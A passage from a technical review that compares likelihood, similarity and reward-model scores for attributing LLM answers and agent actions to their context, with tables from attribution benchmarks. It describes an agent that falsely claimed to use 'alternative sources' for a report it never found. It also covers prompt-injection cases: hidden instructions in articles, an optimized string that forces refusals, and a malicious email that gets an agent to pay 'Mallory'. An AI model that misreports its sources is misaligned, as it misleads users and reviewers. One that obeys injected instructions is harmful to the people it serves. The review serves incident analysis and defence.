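$$r(C, a) = h(a) + f(C, a).$$

The first part depends only on the action, and the second depends on how the action relates to the context. Because the action is fixed, $h(a)$ cancels from every gain. If the score depends almost entirely on $h(a)$, every component gets credit close to zero, including the request that started the run. The components can still be ranked, but random variation or the arbitrary offset may determine the order.

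Mathematics may exaggerate the problem, because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, which makes the question partly redundant. A refund call repeats much less of the conversation before it. It is not yet known whether reward models rely more on the context in such cases or just score the call on how plausible it looks.

Xu and colleagues also changed the question instead of removing it. Pairing a solution with the wrong question had a moderate effect, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had the largest effect of the three changes. The reward model evidently reacted more to a question that contradicted the solution than to a missing question. An attribution test could therefore replace a clause that permits refunds with one that forbids them, instead of deleting the clause, and check whether the reward falls. If reward models respond to matching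 numbers, they could also give spurious credit to a tool result that happens to contain the figure 40, which might raise the reward for a refund of 40 without justifying it.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, found that a reward model can neglect the prompt in conversation as well. They wrote two longer versions of good responses, one faithful and one that drifted slightly from the user's question. An ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters preferred the faithful version 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. The same model ranked 83.2% of the pairs in RewardBench correctly, so a model can have this weakness and still get a respectable benchmark score. The test set was small, though, and a response that ignored the question altogether would presumably have fared worse than one that drifted slightly.

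The model also tended to score longer text higher. When two versions had the same content, it scored the shorter one higher only 24.6% of the time. For a fixed action, this bias is part of $h(a)$ and drops out of the gains, although it still distorts the level of the reward. If the agent acts again in each context, the bias does not drop out, so a component that made the agent's messages longer could get credit for making them better.

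To make the reward model rely more on the prompt, Lu and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, which should be easier when the response answers the question. Using the reconstruction error as an extra training signal raised the preference for faithful versions to 64.2% and the RewardBench score to 86.8%. The preference for the shorter version rose to 48.0%, close to the 50% that would mean no preference.

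The remedy has a drawback for safety reviews. A good refusal doesn't do what a harmful prompt asks, so it can look off-topic, and Lu and colleagues warn that their method may do worse on safety tasks. Accuracy in RewardBench's safety category fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even with a threshold that switched the extra signal off in extreme cases. If the target action is a refusal, the harmful request should raise its reward. A reward model that had learned to reward staying on topic might lower it instead, and the attribution would then count the request against refusing, even though it is the main reason to refuse.

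Before using a reward model for attribution, a reviewer could check how much its score depends on context. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescore each response under the wrong prompt and measure how far the reward falls, in standard deviations of the original scores. For an agent, the reviewer could score a refund in the context of an unrelated run. If the reward barely changes when the whole context is wrong, the change from removing one component is unlikely to mean much.

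## How do likelihood and similarity scores compare on text answers?

Three papers from 2024 directly compared likelihood and similarity scores on question answering and summarization. These tasks are simpler than an agent's run because the context is a document and the output is a short text. None of the papers included a reward model. Most of the models they explained are small and all are now old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

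One paper measured output similarity, while the other two measured how similar each sentence of the document was to the answer.

### Six scores for one answer

In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) call a scoring function a scalarizer because it turns a text into a single number. Their framework, MExGen, removes parts of the document and scores the result in one of six ways.

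| Scalarizer | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | The mean log-probability per token of the original answer, given the altered document |
| Sim | The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new answer and the original |
| BERT | BERTScore, which embeds every token of both answers in context, matches similar tokens and measures how well the two sets match |
| BART | BARTScore, the mean log-probability that a second model assigns to the original answer when its input is the new answer |
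| SUMM | Nearly the same as BART, but with log-odds and always with a summarization model as the second model |
| Log NLI | The log-odds that the two answers entail each other, according to a model trained to recognize entailment |

Only Log Prob uses the probabilities of the model under study. BART has the same form, but the probabilities come from a second model $q$, whose input is the new answer $a_S$ instead of the document:

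$$\text{BART} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q(a_k \mid a_S, a_{<k}).$$

Embeddings often miss reversals of meaning, which log NLI may catch. A new answer that contradicts the original should get a low entailment score even if almost every word is the same. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test such cases.

They explained news summaries by DistilBart (306 million parameters) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion), and answers to questions by Flan-T5-Large (770 million). The tests covered 100 articles each from the news datasets XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and 200 questions from the reading comprehension dataset SQuAD. Their main scheme, C-LIME, fits a linear surrogate to documents with at most three parts missing. They kept the scheme fixed while changing the score, which the other two papers did not do for similarity.

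### How far the attributions agreed

Sim and BERT produced similar rankings, as did BART and SUMM, which used the same second model. Agreement between these two pairs was weaker; BERT and SUMM had an average rank correlation of 0.75 on XSUM and 0.83 on SQuAD. Log Prob clearly differed from all the others.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also treated each attribution as a list of credits and computed the cosine between lists. For Log Prob and SUMM, it was about 0.61 on XSUM and 0.78 on SQuAD. The XSUM figure is more informative because the second model in SUMM was DistilBart itself, so both scores relied on the same model's probabilities and their attributions still differed. This is probably because DistilBart received the altered article for Log Prob and only the new summary for SUMM.

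To test which attribution is better when they disagree, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the document, a few at a time, and measured how far the output's score fell. They repeated the test with BERTScore, log-probability and BARTScore. When they measured with log-probability or BARTScore, the attribution built from that same score generally did best. But Log Prob did well on all three, and the paper recommends it wherever log-probabilities are available. Its result on BERTScore is better evidence than its result on log-probability, the score it was built from, because BERTScore compares the text the model actually wrote.

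BERT was the best substitute for Log Prob when only text was available. On XSUM, its rankings were closer to Log Prob's than SUMM's were, and on SQuAD the two were about equally close.

The attribution method sometimes mattered more than the scoring function. PartitionSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, used log-probability as its score, but C-LIME with BERTScore could still find parts of the document whose removal lowered the log-probability further. When both methods used log-probability on XSUM, the area under the curve up to the removal of 20% of the tokens was 14.7 for C-LIME and 10.7 for PartitionSHAP. PartitionSHAP also divides the text differently, which may account for some of the gap.

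### Which explanation people believed

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed news articles with highlighted attributions to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company. Participants chose the version they thought better explained how DistilBart produced its summary. With C-LIME, 54.5% chose the attribution based on BERTScore, 35.2% chose the one based on log-probability, and the rest considered them identical. With the paper's approximation of Shapley values, the split was 60.2% to 34.1%.

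This measures how convincing an explanation looks. The participants could see the article and the summary but not how removing parts of the article affected the summary, so they may have favoured highlights that matched the summary's content. If so, they were judging which text supports the summary, not which text caused the model to write it. Incident reviewers could make the same mistake and trust a similarity-based attribution because it looks right.

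### Sentence similarity as a baseline

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with the cosine similarity between each context sentence and the statement they wanted to explain. They tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of HotpotQA, CNN/Daily Mail and TyDi QA. Each TyDi QA question is about a whole Wikipedia article.

They used two metrics. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ sentences to which a method gives the most credit. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is

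$$\log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus T_k).$$

A larger drop means that the method found sentences on which the answer depended more heavily. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether the credits $w_i$ also predict the effect of removing arbitrary sentences. It uses random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the context, adds up the credits in each, and computes the rank correlation $\rho$ between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer:

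$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(a \mid C_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} w_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

With only 32 altered contexts per answer, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the similarity baseline on both metrics. Further tests with Mistral-7B, and on questions from a search engine, gave the same result.

The LDS puts similarity at a disadvantage even when it ranks the right sentence first. Suppose four sentences have similarities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 with the answer, and only the first affects it. Similarity ranks that sentence first and gets the best possible top-1 drop. But summing the scores predicts more support from the three irrelevant sentences together (0.9) than from the one that matters (0.5). Subtracting 0.3 from every score would correct this prediction without changing the ranking.

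In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) tested the same kind of similarity on much larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They used about 1,000 questions each from SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. As their reference, they computed the leave-one-out drop in log-probability for every sentence or paragraph and used a statistical test to select those with unusually large drops.

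The metric was mean average precision, which is 1 when a method ranks all the selected sources above the rest. If only one source was selected and a method ranks it third, the average precision for that question is ⅓. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, could match the reference better than embedding similarity with no more computing time.

### Metrics built from log-probability

Likelihood does well in these results partly because of how the tests are designed. Leave-one-out picks the sentence whose removal lowers log-probability the most, and the top-1 log-probability drop measures the same quantity, so no other score can do better on that metric. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore call leave-one-out an "oracle" for it. AttriBoT's tests use leave-one-out as the reference. That suits the paper's aim of approximating leave-one-out with less compute, but the tests can't show that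 leave-one-out finds the right source.

The circularity is only partial, because both papers intervene on the model and observe a real effect. A similarity score that selected influential sentences would also do well. The similarity baseline's weaker results are therefore some evidence that the sentences most similar to an answer are often not the ones it depended on most.

A metric built from log-probability can't reveal errors it shares with the log-likelihood score, such as sensitivity to wording. In a hypothetical example, removing sentence X changes only how the model phrases its answer, while removing sentence Y usually changes the answer itself.

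| Sentence removed | Probability of the recorded wording | Probability of the same answer in any wording | Log-probability drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.90 | – |
| X | 0.06 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

Leave-one-out ranks X first and gets a top-1 drop of 2.30. A similarity score that ranked Y first would get only 1.10 and appear worse, even though sentence Y determines the model's answer.

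Redundancy distorts AttriBoT's reference in a similar way. If two sentences state the same fact, their drops may be too small for either to enter the reference, and a similarity score that ranked both at the top would lose precision. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before using AttriBoT, which would reduce the problem.

The later *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines the quality of an attribution by the same metrics, top-$k$ drop and LDS.

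Human annotations avoid the circularity, but they mark the sentences that support the correct answer, not necessarily those the model used. In AttriBoT's tests on HotpotQA, which has such annotations, an approximation 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out lost only 10% of the mean average precision against them. Pan and colleagues found that their scheme ranked a marked sentence first for 78% of 200 questions, compared with 68% for an approximation of Shapley values and 5.5% for a random ranking. Agreement with the annotations is reassuring when the model answers correctly for the expected reasons, but an accurate attribution could score poorly if the model relied on something else.

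### Testing with the generated answer

A more independent test is to remove the top-ranked sentences, have the model answer again and measure how much the answer changes. Pan and colleagues did this alongside the log-probability test, using 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. They compared the new and original answers with BERTScore, where a lower value means a larger change. The table adds BERTScore and a random ranking to the log-probability drops reported earlier for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA with one sentence removed.

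| Method | Log-probability drop | BERTScore of the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' scheme | 0.521 | 0.509 |
| Shapley approximation | 0.475 | 0.562 |
| ContextCite | 0.429 | 0.601 |
| Random | 0.024 | 0.803 |

Both metrics ranked the methods in the same order. This held on all three datasets, whether Pan and colleagues removed one, three or five sentences, except for one tie in log-probability. On average, then, a larger drop in log-probability went with a larger change in what the model wrote, and wording effects like that of sentence X were too weak to change the ranking.

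All these methods used likelihood to assign credit, so the experiment doesn't compare likelihood with similarity. BERTScore would also be a poor metric for that comparison, because it is a similarity score and could favour similarity-based methods. It may miss a changed digit or a reversed instruction too. A neutral metric would measure something that neither score does, such as whether the model still chose the same option or named the same person.

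Trinh and colleagues propose one such check, based on accuracy. Let $A_{\text{full}}$ be the model's accuracy with the full context and $A_{\text{none}}$ its accuracy without any. For the top-ranked passages, they measure

$$\text{utility} = \frac{A_{\text{top only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{top removed}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

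Utility is high if the selected passages are sufficient for a correct answer, and removal impact is high if they are necessary. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, before fine-tuning, when each method selected one passage.

| Method | Utility | Removal impact | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
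| AttriBoT | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

TokenShapley is the closest of the four to a similarity score, because it searches for nearest neighbours among the model's internal representations. It had the lowest combined score whether the methods selected one, two or three passages. This favours likelihood on a metric that doesn't use likelihood, but the evidence is modest. The other three methods' values for utility and removal impact are all rounded multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that the context raised accuracy by only a few points and small differences could be due to chance. TokenShapley also differs from an ordinary embedding model, which doesn't use the acting model's representations.

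Accuracy is also limited for incident reviews because it measures support for the correct answer, while reviewers often want to explain a wrong action. Removing a passage that misled the model would raise accuracy, so the passage would have a negative removal impact even if an attribution method correctly ranked it first.

### Planting the cause

Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting a cause themselves. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles and checked whether ContextCite ranked the inserted text first. An automatically optimized attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite identified the inserted text in 90 of them. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of a similarly small set of optimized ones. One miss involved an instruction to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player. It changed only a detail, and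 most of the answer still came from the original article.

Another apparent miss involved a string of characters that the researchers inserted to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York. ContextCite instead gave its top rank to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the string, so ContextCite may well have been right. Planted text is a reliable reference only if removing it changes the model's behavior.

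Cohen-Wang and colleagues reported this test only for ContextCite. A fair comparison would run likelihood and similarity on the same successful attacks, with the same scheme and the same number of altered contexts, and count how often each score ranked the planted text first. Sentence similarity would probably find some of the handwritten attacks. One of them tells the model to discuss the transformer architecture in an answer about the Transformers comics, so if it succeeds, the answer shares the instruction's subject. Sentence similarity would probably miss a meaningless string that causes a refusal, because the string and the refusal have almost nothing in common. Output similarity should do better there, since removing the string would replace the refusal with a summary.

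## How well do the scores find the cause of an agent's action?

Three papers from 2026 tested attribution on agents' recorded actions and compared the results with annotators' judgements of the cause. All three used log-likelihood. One also used embeddings, but only to adjust another score, and none used a reward model. The evidence on agents is therefore mostly about how the accuracy of log-likelihood varies with the scheme, the model that computes it and the kind of action.

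### Hit@1 and mean reciprocal rank

Suppose a method ranks the components of $N$ runs, and the annotated cause in run $n$ has rank $r_n$. Two metrics summarize the result:

$$\text{Hit@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[r_n = 1], \qquad \text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_n}.$$

Hit@1 is the share of runs in which the cause ranks first, and Hit@3 and Hit@5 are the shares in which it ranks in the top three and top five. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives partial credit for lower positions. If the cause ranks first in one run and fourth in another, Hit@1 is 0.5 and MRR is 0.625. If it ranks second in both, Hit@1 is 0 and MRR is 0.5. Hit@1 suits a reviewer who will read only one component, and MRR suits one who will work down the list.

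Both metrics depend on the length of the run. A random ranking of five components has an expected Hit@1 of 0.20 and an expected MRR of 0.46, while for 20 components these fall to 0.05 and 0.18. An MRR of 0.5 is therefore close to chance in a run with five components but well above it in a run with 20.

### Eight hand-picked cases

Qian and colleagues measured accuracy only for sentences within components that prefix gain had already selected. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produced the eight trajectories and computed the probabilities, so the test didn't involve a proxy. Five people independently marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept only those that all five marked. A method scored a hit if any of its top sentences was among those kept.

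| Method | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop plus Hold | 0.9375 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 1.0000 |
| ContextCite | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

Every figure is a multiple of one-sixteenth, so the averages probably cover 16 components, two from each trajectory. In that case, Drop plus Hold was right 15 times and leave-one-out 13 times. If the two methods were equally good and disagreed on only two components, both disagreements would favour Drop plus Hold a quarter of the time. The test was also easy, since all three methods nearly always ranked a marked sentence in their top five.

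Only case studies support the choice of component, though some are instructive. In one, an agent searched the web for a report, failed to find it and wrote a training manual about it anyway, claiming to have used "alternative sources". Prefix gain scored the user's request highest, and that request had described the report's findings in detail. This is good evidence against the agent's claim about its sources.

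### Prefix gain and leave-one-out on 1,349 runs

Chen and colleagues tested the choice of component on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,351 annotated runs, and they report results for 1,349. The runs come from AgentDojo, which tests agents that read malicious instructions in tool results; Agent3Sigma Stage, which has conversations with many turns; and Agent3Sigma Canary, which has real tools and files. They applied two schemes to log-likelihood.

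| Target action | Source | Runs | Prefix gain: Hit@1 (MRR) | Leave-one-out: Hit@1 (MRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task action | AgentDojo | 409 | 0.621 (0.802) | 0.372 (0.652) |
| Unsafe action | AgentDojo | 231 | 0.351 (0.564) | 0.602 (0.738) |
| Unsafe action | Stage | 186 | 0.312 (0.527) | 0.597 (0.749) |
| Unsafe action | Canary | 114 | 0.368 (0.596) | 0.325 (0.534) |
| Refusal | Stage | 308 | 0.130 (0.487) | 0.714 (0.801) |
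| Refusal | Canary | 101 | 0.228 (0.560) | 0.644 (0.768) |
| All | All | 1,349 | 0.369 (0.616) | 0.537 (0.713) |

Prefix gain did best on task actions, with a Hit@1 of 0.621, and worst on refusals, with 0.154 over both sources. Leave-one-out reversed the order, with 0.372 on task actions, 0.541 on unsafe actions and 0.697 on refusals. Task actions were easier to attribute only with prefix gain, although Chen and colleagues describe them as consistently easier. The reversal also occurs within AgentDojo, so differences between the sources can't explain it.

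The schemes' definitions suggest an explanation. For the last component before the action, prefix gain and the leave-one-out drop both compare the full context with the context without that component, so they differ only in scale. They can differ by more than scale only for earlier components.

In 205 of the refusals, the annotated cause came immediately before the refusal. Leave-one-out ranked it first in 94.6% of these runs, and prefix gain did so in 18.0%. Both schemes made the same comparison for the cause, so prefix gain must usually have scored something earlier higher. A likely candidate is an opening message that made any reply on the subject more probable. Leave-one-out scores such a message low because the rest of the conversation supplies the same subject and format.

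An example with invented log-likelihoods shows how this could happen. A refusal has a log-likelihood of −60 after the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), −25 after the user's opening message and −5 after a harmful request. Without the opening message, the final value would be −6. A payment that the user asked for has a log-likelihood of −40 after the system prompt, −15 after the request and −3 after a tool returns the invoice. Without the request, the final value would be −8, because the invoice also suggests a payment.

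| Target action | Component | Prefix gain | Leave-one-out drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Opening message | 35 | 1 |
| Refusal | Harmful request | 20 | 20 |
| Payment | User's request | 25 | 5 |
| Payment | Tool result | 12 | 12 |

Prefix gain finds the cause of the payment, and leave-one-out finds the cause of the refusal. The cause of a task action is usually the user's request, which comes near the start. The causes of refusals and unsafe actions often come later, and leave-one-out is better at finding those.

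The results by distance fit this account. In the 292 runs where other steps came between the user's request and a task action, leave-one-out ranked the annotated cause first in only 12.0% of cases, compared with 46.9% for prefix gain. But leave-one-out's MRR on these runs was 0.512, so the cause must have ranked second in at least 59% of them. Later steps ranked above it, as one would expect when they repeat or develop the request. A reviewer who read the top two components would have found the cause in most of these runs.

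Chen and colleagues also marked chains of contributing steps in some unsafe runs. Leave-one-out was better at finding the steps that carried out the unsafe action, which come late in a run. On average, its top three components included 64–90% of these steps, depending on the source, compared with 26–66% for prefix gain. In Stage and Canary, prefix gain was better at finding the steps that spread the attacker's influence. It was worse at this in AgentDojo, where only 30 runs had such a chain.

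A useful baseline is a rule that always picks the component just before the action. The distances reported by Chen and colleagues imply that this rule would be right for 28.6% of task actions, 35.6% of unsafe actions and 50.1% of refusals. Over all runs it would be right 37.9% of the time, slightly more often than prefix gain. Leave-one-out beats the rule for every type of action, by 9 to 20 percentage points. Those margins are a better measure of what the likelihood calculation adds than raw accuracy is.

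### Answers to an auditor's question

Liu and colleagues built A³Bench, whose 1,396 items each include a question about one aspect of an action. Policy questions ask which rule governed the action, and parameter questions ask where a value in the tool call came from. Failure questions ask about the effect of an earlier error, and safety questions ask what led to a harmful action. The main test used 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1. The median run there has 23 steps before the action, so choosing a step at random would be right about 4% of the time.

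Liu and colleagues used three small proxy models to compare three likelihood methods with their own gradient method, which contrasts the recorded action with an alternative.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B: Hit@1 (MRR) | Granite 3.3-2B: Hit@1 (MRR) | SmolLM3-3B: Hit@1 (MRR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix gain | 0.26 (0.44) | 0.00 (0.23) | 0.07 (0.31) |
| Leave-one-out | 0.45 (0.56) | 0.32 (0.45) | 0.34 (0.46) |
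| ContextCite | 0.42 (0.54) | 0.38 (0.49) | 0.37 (0.50) |
| Gradient method | 0.38 (0.57) | 0.57 (0.69) | 0.54 (0.67) |

With Granite, prefix gain ranked the annotated source first for one question in 1,041, far below chance, but ranked it in the top three for 41.9% of questions. The first component may have taken first place almost every time, because its gain is measured from an empty context and could be very large. With SmolLM3, prefix gain had a Hit@3 of 0.512, almost as high as leave-one-out's 0.520. Excluding the first component, or starting from the tool descriptions instead of an empty context, might remove much of the gap in Hit@1.

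The likelihood methods were at a disadvantage because they didn't take the auditor's question as input, so they gave the same ranking for every question about an action. Conflicts between questions can't account for most of the errors, since at least 601 of the 871 GPT-4.1 runs have only one question. But even a single question may be about a minor part of the action, such as one argument out of five.

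Liu and colleagues also tested how much the question helps by keeping the run and the action fixed and replacing the question with a vague one, such as which step was the source of the action. In 40 runs with several kinds of question, the MRR of their gradient method fell from 0.671 to 0.510. In 40 runs with questions about different parameters, a question that didn't name the parameter lowered it from 0.515 to 0.228. A wrong but valid question lowered it further, to 0.355 in the first set and 0.180 in the second. The method's lead over the likelihood methods in the table may therefore come largely from the question.

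A fairer comparison is between leave-one-out and a plain gradient of the action's log-likelihood, since neither uses the question. With an adjustment for component length, the gradient's MRR was 0.55 on Granite and 0.57 on SmolLM3, about 0.10 above leave-one-out. On Qwen it was 0.37, compared with 0.56 for leave-one-out. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the best scheme for one proxy is the best for another.

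### Embedding relevance

The full gradient method also uses embeddings, in the nearest thing to a test of embedding similarity in the three studies. Let $a_i$ be the gradient score of token $i$, $e_i$ its embedding in the proxy's input layer, and $\hat q$ the mean embedding of the content words in the auditor's question. The adjusted score is

$$w_i = a_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(e_i, \hat q)}{\tau}\right).$$

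The parameter $\tau$ controls how strongly similarity affects a token's weight. At $\tau = 0.1$, which worked best for Qwen and Granite, a token whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. At $\tau = 1$, the best value for SmolLM3, it gets 1.1 times the weight.

| Proxy | MRR for the source, without and with relevance | Mean average precision for intermediate steps, without and with relevance |
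|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.501, 0.571 | 0.686, 0.685 |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 0.660, 0.694 | 0.781, 0.739 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.663, 0.668 | 0.736, 0.725 |

Relevance helped find the source, especially with Qwen, but slightly worsened the ranking of the steps between the source and the action. This may be because short replies in those steps share few words with the question.

These results provide little evidence about context-action similarity, because Liu and colleagues compare the context with the question instead of the action. The embeddings represent single tokens regardless of the surrounding text, so they mostly reflect vocabulary. Liu and colleagues also use them only to reweight a score that already measures sensitivity. All three proxies did best at intermediate values of $\tau$, which suggests that relevance works better as a supplement to the gradient than as the dominant signal.

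### Asking a language model directly

A reviewer could skip the scores and give a language model the log, the action and the question. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the annotated source for 60.4% of questions, GPT-4.1 for 57.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 55.6%. Liu and colleagues identified the source for 64.5% of questions with an ensemble of their three proxies.

The ensemble's lead depends on a small language model's judgement of the text as well as on the scores. If all three proxies rank the same component first, the ensemble accepts that answer. This happened for 37.9% of questions, and 77.2% of those answers were correct. Otherwise a fourth small model, Qwen3.5-4B, reads the log and chooses among the components that any proxy placed in its top three. When Liu and colleagues resolved disagreements by adding up the ranks instead, accuracy was 57.2%, below Claude's.

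The ensemble's lead over Claude is also uncertain, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (61.2–67.8% for the ensemble and 57.3–63.6% for Claude). On the 839 questions left after Liu and colleagues excluded those with a disputed source, the ensemble was right for 70.4% and Claude for 67.9%. But when each kind of question had equal weight, Claude led by 66.4% to 65.0%. The differences between kinds of question are much larger than these averages show.

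| Kind of question | Ensemble | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Parameter | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Failure | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

In the policy questions, Claude often chose a general statement of what the agent could do rather than the specific rule. For example, a retail agent asked a customer to confirm a new address before saving it. The ensemble found the annotated source, the rule requiring explicit confirmation, but Claude picked a sentence saying that the agent could help users.

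Both were highly accurate on unsafe behaviour. All of these questions come from AgentDojo, where the cause can be as obvious as an instruction in a file to send money to an unfamiliar account. A language model can recognise such text as an attack without assessing whether it influenced the agent, so the accuracy may not carry over to causes that look harmless, such as the agent's memory of a refund that was rated well.

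### Later mentions of the same value

The ensemble did worst on parameter questions. It chose a later mention of the information on nearly half of them, and these cases made up 73.3% of its errors on parameter questions.

In one run, a customer asked an agent to find a new address in past orders. A tool result at step 12 contained the ZIP code 77242. At step 17 the agent used that code to change the address on a pending order, and in the target action it used the code again to update the customer's account. The ensemble chose step 17 as the cause, while Claude correctly chose step 12. Neither the gradient nor the similarity to the question depends on which mention of the code came first.

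The earlier mention was often among the ensemble's candidates. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 45.1% when Qwen3.5-4B chose from each proxy's top three candidates for every parameter question, including those where the proxies agreed. With the top five, it reached 51.5%, still well below Claude's 67.7%. An exact search of the log for "77242" would have found step 12, and would probably work for many parameters that the agent copied unchanged.

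### Related scores on failed runs

Researchers have tested reward models on a related task, finding the step where a failed run went wrong. The Who&When benchmark contains failed runs by teams of agents and labels the decisive error in each. This task differs from attribution because a cause need not be an error, as in the refund case, and a faulty step may have no effect on the action under review.

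Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, derive a score for each step from two versions of a language model, one before and one after reinforcement learning. If training maximizes reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, then at the optimum

$$A(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the trained and original models and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The advantage $A$ measures how much better action $a$ is than the average action in state $s$. Oh and colleagues report that this score beat trained reward models across their tests, and that on Who&When it came close to a method trained specifically to find the faulty step.

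The advantage might also suit attribution, because comparing an action with others in the same context removes the arbitrary offset in ordinary rewards. Its prefix gain would be $\beta$ times the difference between the log-likelihood gain in the trained model and the gain in the original one. If a memory entry made a refund 30 times as probable in the trained model and 10 times in the original, the prefix gain would be $\beta \ln 3$. If it made the refund 30 times as probable in both, the prefix gain would be zero, even though the entry had a large influence. Oh and colleagues use the advantage to judge steps, so whether it works for crediting context is an open question.

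*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal representations instead of text embeddings. The method averages the representations of the tokens in each step and finds the main directions in which steps from other failed runs vary. A step scores high if it has little in common with a selected set of those directions. The score measures how unusual the step is, rather than how similar it is to the action.

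They found that scoring steps separately tends to place the error too late, because the consequences of a mistake can look stranger than the mistake. In their example, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover. Their remedy uses the model's attention to estimate which earlier steps each later step depends on, and passes part of the later step's score back:

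$$\tilde S(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma B_i,$$

where $S$ is the original score, $B_i$ is the weighted average score of the later steps that depend on step $i$, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the wrong click scores 2 and a failed retry that depends on it scores 3. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the click rises to 3.5 and overtakes the retry.

With Qwen3.5-9B, the method found the exact step in 47.6% of test runs from the automatically generated part of Who&When and 34.5% from the handmade part. The best competing method with the same model reached 39.7% and 21.8%. A similar correction might help with the late mentions in A³Bench, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested theirs only on finding errors.

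### Labels and interventions

In all three attribution studies, the reference answers are judgements about a finished record. Language models drafted the labels for the two larger benchmarks, and people reviewed them. In A³Bench, two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 items they both checked. However, at least one of them questioned the source of 246 of the 1,396 items, each time because another source was plausible. Chen and colleagues also say that some of their runs have more than one plausible explanation.

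Even a label that everyone accepts may mark something other than the influence a score measures. The annotated source of the ZIP code is its first appearance, but the agent may have copied it from step 17. A method that ranks step 17 first would then have found what influenced the agent, though not where the ZIP code first appeared. In a failure question, a customer gives the wrong email address, the lookup fails, and the agent tries again with a second address. The annotated source of the second lookup is the first lookup, but removing the error message or the customer's correction might well change the agent's action more than removing the first lookup would.

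Another result from Liu and colleagues raises the same doubt. They compared Qwen3.5-9B's attributions for its own runs with those of proxy models. Two Granite models were worse at reproducing the agent's actions but ranked the annotated sources higher. Liu and colleagues take this as support for using proxies. It also suggests that matching the labels depends more on reading the record well than on having information about what influenced the acting model, since otherwise we would expect that model to have an advantage.

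In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They propose saving the agent's environment partway through a run, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting it continue. To check a label in the Mallory case, for example, a researcher could remove the malicious email and count how often the agent still pays Mallory. Unedited runs from the same saved state would provide the baseline.

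If the email has already changed the environment, this test measures only the email's direct effect. Suppose the email had made the agent save Mallory as a trusted contact. Removing the email from the history would leave the contact in place, and the agent might still pay her. Measuring the full effect would require restarting the run from before the agent read the email.

Restoring a saved state accurately is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states with a fixed sequence of actions instead of a language model, in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always matched each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position of the random-number generator, and saving it too removed every divergence.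 The final outcome was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the fault.

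## What does each score cost, and what access does it need?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose editing a run's history and letting the agent continue, which requires a saved environment and many new runs. Scoring a finished record usually takes fewer resources, but the amount varies greatly between scores, and some scores need access to the acting model that a reviewer may not have.

### The work for 40 components

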